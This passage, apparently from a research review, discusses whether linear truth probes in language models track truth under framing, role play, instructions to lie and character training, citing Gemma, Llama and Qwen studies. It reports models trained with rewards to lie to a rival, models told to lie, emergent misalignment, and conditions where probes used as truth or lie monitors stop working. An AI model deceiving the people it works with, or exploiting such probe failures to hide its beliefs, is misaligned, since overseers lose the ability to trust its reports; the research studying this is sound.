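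A probe may score a false claim as false in a bare prompt but as true after some framing. The model's belief may have changed. Or the model may be tracking what is true within the text, just as a reader knows that Sherlock Holmes lives on Baker Street in the stories without believing that he lived in the real London. The remaining possibility is that the probe failed to transfer to the framed prompt, as in the opposite-day example, and its score no longer measures truth.

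| Explanation | Results that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The belief changed | The model reasons from the claim, defends it when challenged and keeps it after the framing ends |
| The model tracks truth within the text | The signal follows the speaker or story, switches back when that changes and leaves unrelated facts alone |
| The probe failed to transfer | A probe trained on examples with the same framing recovers the original truth labels |

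A model might have both a signal for truth in the world and another for truth within the text, and a probe trained on ordinary prompts could pick up the wrong one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models have both. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2024), probes could decode both what a story's character believed and what was the case.

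### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B using yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They wrote each possible answer into the conversation and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could score answers the model wouldn't have given. Their measure is:

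margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

The margin is positive if the probe favours the factual answers and negative if it favours the others.

An opposite-day conversation was enough to make it negative. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training set, as in the last column of the table above, and tested the new probe on two longer conversations. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation. The researchers replayed the chatbot's lines as if they were Gemma's. The table shows how often Gemma's answers were factually correct.

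| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The probe's margin followed the same pattern, staying positive for basic facts and turning negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. A conversation that Gemma took part in had a similar effect.

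The margin for basic facts stayed steady, which rules out a general breakdown of the probe. A lasting change of belief is also unlikely, because when two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies moved the signal part of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the role the model is playing.

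Openly fictional stories had much less effect on the signal. A story about a civilisation inside the sun, written at the user's request, hardly moved it, and one about a conscious language model moved it only somewhat more. The signal therefore seems to depend on what the model's own character has been saying, rather than on whatever the text presents as true. A question asked after a story has ended is also naturally about the real world.

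The probe may still have failed to transfer on the questions that flipped. Opposite-day examples teach a probe to ignore one kind of reversal, but it may still respond to answers that suit a mystic. Training a probe on factual answers inside the chakras conversation would help settle this. A steering test gives some reason to suspect failed transfer. Steering Gemma along a direction that made it say "yes" more often in a bare prompt made it say "no" more often after the chakras conversation, though not after the one about consciousness. The researchers took this direction from activations just before the answer, so the test doesn't directly assess the main probe.

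The flips were also weaker in smaller models. They weakened in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced only the opposite-day result. That model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance to begin with.

### Instructions to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under a neutral prompt, an instruction to be honest or an instruction to lie. On simple affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97.3% of the time under the neutral prompt, 97.1% when told to be honest and 10.3% when told to lie. The corresponding figures for Gemma-2-9B were 98.1%, 97.9% and 15.9%. Other models complied much less with the instruction to lie. Mistral-7B, for example, was still right 92.2%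 of the time.

Probes on Llama and Gemma could predict the instructed answer under all three prompts, and Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when a model is told to lie. But they trained a separate probe for each prompt, with the instructed answer as the label. When a model is told to lie, that label is the opposite of the true answer, so the probe could be detecting either the truth or the planned lie. A single truth probe that worked on all three prompts without retraining would be stronger evidence.

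The "flip" in the paper's title comes from a different tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks an activation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Average features under the honest and neutral prompts stayed very similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means identical in direction. Under the honest and deceptive prompts, the averages diverged sharply around layers 10 to 16 of Llama, and some features were active almost only under one of the two.

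These features respond to the instruction. The averages pool true and false statements, so they can't show whether the signal for any particular claim reversed. The honest prompt partly controls for extra wording, but every prompt that mentioned dishonesty also asked for it, so some features may be responding only to words like "dishonest". The researchers also didn't try steering. Their results don't rule out any of the three explanations.

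*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how far a probe can mislead when two labels agree throughout its training. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those examples could learn either one.

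Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival in every test. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies then had a ranking score of 0.006 on conversations with rivals (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1). In those conversations the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so the same probe must score 0.994 as a probe for the required answer. A new probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

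The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may have contributed. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. The result shows that the truth was still readable while the model lied, but not whether the model used it.

Retraining a probe for every prompt can also make it look as if some prompts reverse the model's truth signal. Jayabahu compared 14 prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on each prompt's ally conversations had ranking scores from 0.080 to 1.000 with rivals, while a single fixed probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000. On one prompt, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect with allies. A probe that is perfect under ordinary framing may therefore fail to track truth when the framing changes.

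### Claims a character would have believed

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares false claims that were believed in a character's time with false claims on the same topics that the character would also have rejected. An example of the first kind is the view, held in Darwin's time, that an invisible aether carries light. Since both kinds are false, a signal of truth in the world should be the same for both.

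They tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B with 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of a period. They had trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false statements in plain text, so they checked that it also worked in a chat format. At the layer they chose for each model, it ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% of the time in Llama and 99% in Qwen. At some earlier layers of Llama it did no better than chance, so a careless choice of layer could have produced a meaningless result.

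Playing a character did affect the probe's scores. With a prompt describing the character, or after finetuning on 300 answers in the character's voice, false claims believed in the character's time kept higher scores than other false claims for all 15 characters. Giving the model neutral facts, or facts from other characters' lives, had no such effect. But the scores stayed well below those for true claims. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, claims believed in the character's time scored 0.43 in the finetuned Llama, only 0.05 higher than before finetuning.

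The table compares this with two other kinds of training on Llama. *Open Character Training* teaches a model a character's voice and worldview from a written account, then trains it further on the character's descriptions of itself. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow material, in this case bad medical advice.

| Training | Rise in probe score | False claims defended | False claims used in reasoning |
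|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is only roughly comparable with the characters because it uses different claims. Its probe score comes from falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, and its other figures also include milder topics.

A model trained on in-character answers usually withdrew a claim when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", often without leaving the role. When a claim was both true and accepted in the character's era, the model defended it 64.9% of the time, so it didn't give in to every challenge. For ordinary role play, the behaviour and the probe results are both evidence against a change of belief.

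Open Character Training may have changed what the model believes to some extent. Afterwards, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The original probe also gave higher scores to claims from the character's time, but only a probe retrained on the new model gave lower scores to truths that people of the period rejected. The direction separating true from false had turned by about 66 degrees (a cosine of 0.40), so the original probe no longer measured it well.

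Context can turn this direction too, without any training. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the angle between the directions with and without a relevant passage in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. If the gap between true and false keeps its length and turns by an angle θ, a fixed probe registers only this much of it:

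remaining separation = original separation × cos θ

The probe keeps half its separation between true and false claims at 60 degrees and none at 90, and beyond that it ranks false claims above true ones. A probe trained on claims without framing is therefore least reliable when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, which is when researchers most want to rely on it.

Probe scores partly predict behaviour. The models that Sturgeon and colleagues trained on in-character answers had about a 7% chance of defending a claim that scored one standard deviation below average, and a 27% chance of defending one that scored one standard deviation above.

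### Changing only the label

No experiment seems to have changed only the name of a claim's source and measured the effect with a truth probe. Jhang notes that existing studies of source labels mostly measure answers, accuracy or a single probability. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) comes closer for truth markers. It presents the false claim that someone is an administrator both as rumour and as fact, and a probe perfectly separates the hedged versions from the confident ones. But that probe detects hedging rather than whether the claim is true, and it is applied to a model that turns text into vectors for search.

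The closest test of a truth marker is the older study by Schouten and colleagues, on Llama 2 and OLMo models. Their prompts call a first claim "correct" or "incorrect", and a probe then estimates the probability that a second claim, which follows from the first or conflicts with it, is true. For example, if children are playing in water, it follows that they are wet. The table gives the average probability of truth from one Llama 2 7B probe that was trained on claims presented alone.

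| Material | Second claim | First claim called "correct" | First claim called "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Follows from the first | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| School science | Conflicts with the first | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Description of an unseen picture | Follows from the first | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Description of an unseen picture | Conflicts with the first | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In school science, the marker moved the signal by 17 to 19 points in the right direction. For pictures it had almost no effect, and the small changes went the wrong way. A sensible reader would have relied on the marker more for pictures, because the model could judge the science without it, but only the marker indicated whether a picture's description was accurate. A probe trained on claims with a first claim present did respond to the marker for pictures, but only by 9 points.

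Much of the change in the probes' scores had nothing to do with meaning. For many of the probes trained on claims alone, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters shifted the score about as much as a relevant claim did. A test of source labels would therefore need a sham label as a control, as well as a probe trained across all the labels.

Steering suggests that the model uses this signal when it processes later claims. When the researchers pushed Llama 2 13B's representation of the first claim towards "false", the signal for claims that followed from it fell by up to about ten points. A marker on one sentence could affect later claims in the same way. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, whether the prompt called the first claim correct affected the signal more in the instruction-trained version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training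 makes a model more likely to represent a statement as true because the prompt asserts it, even when the model would otherwise represent it as false.
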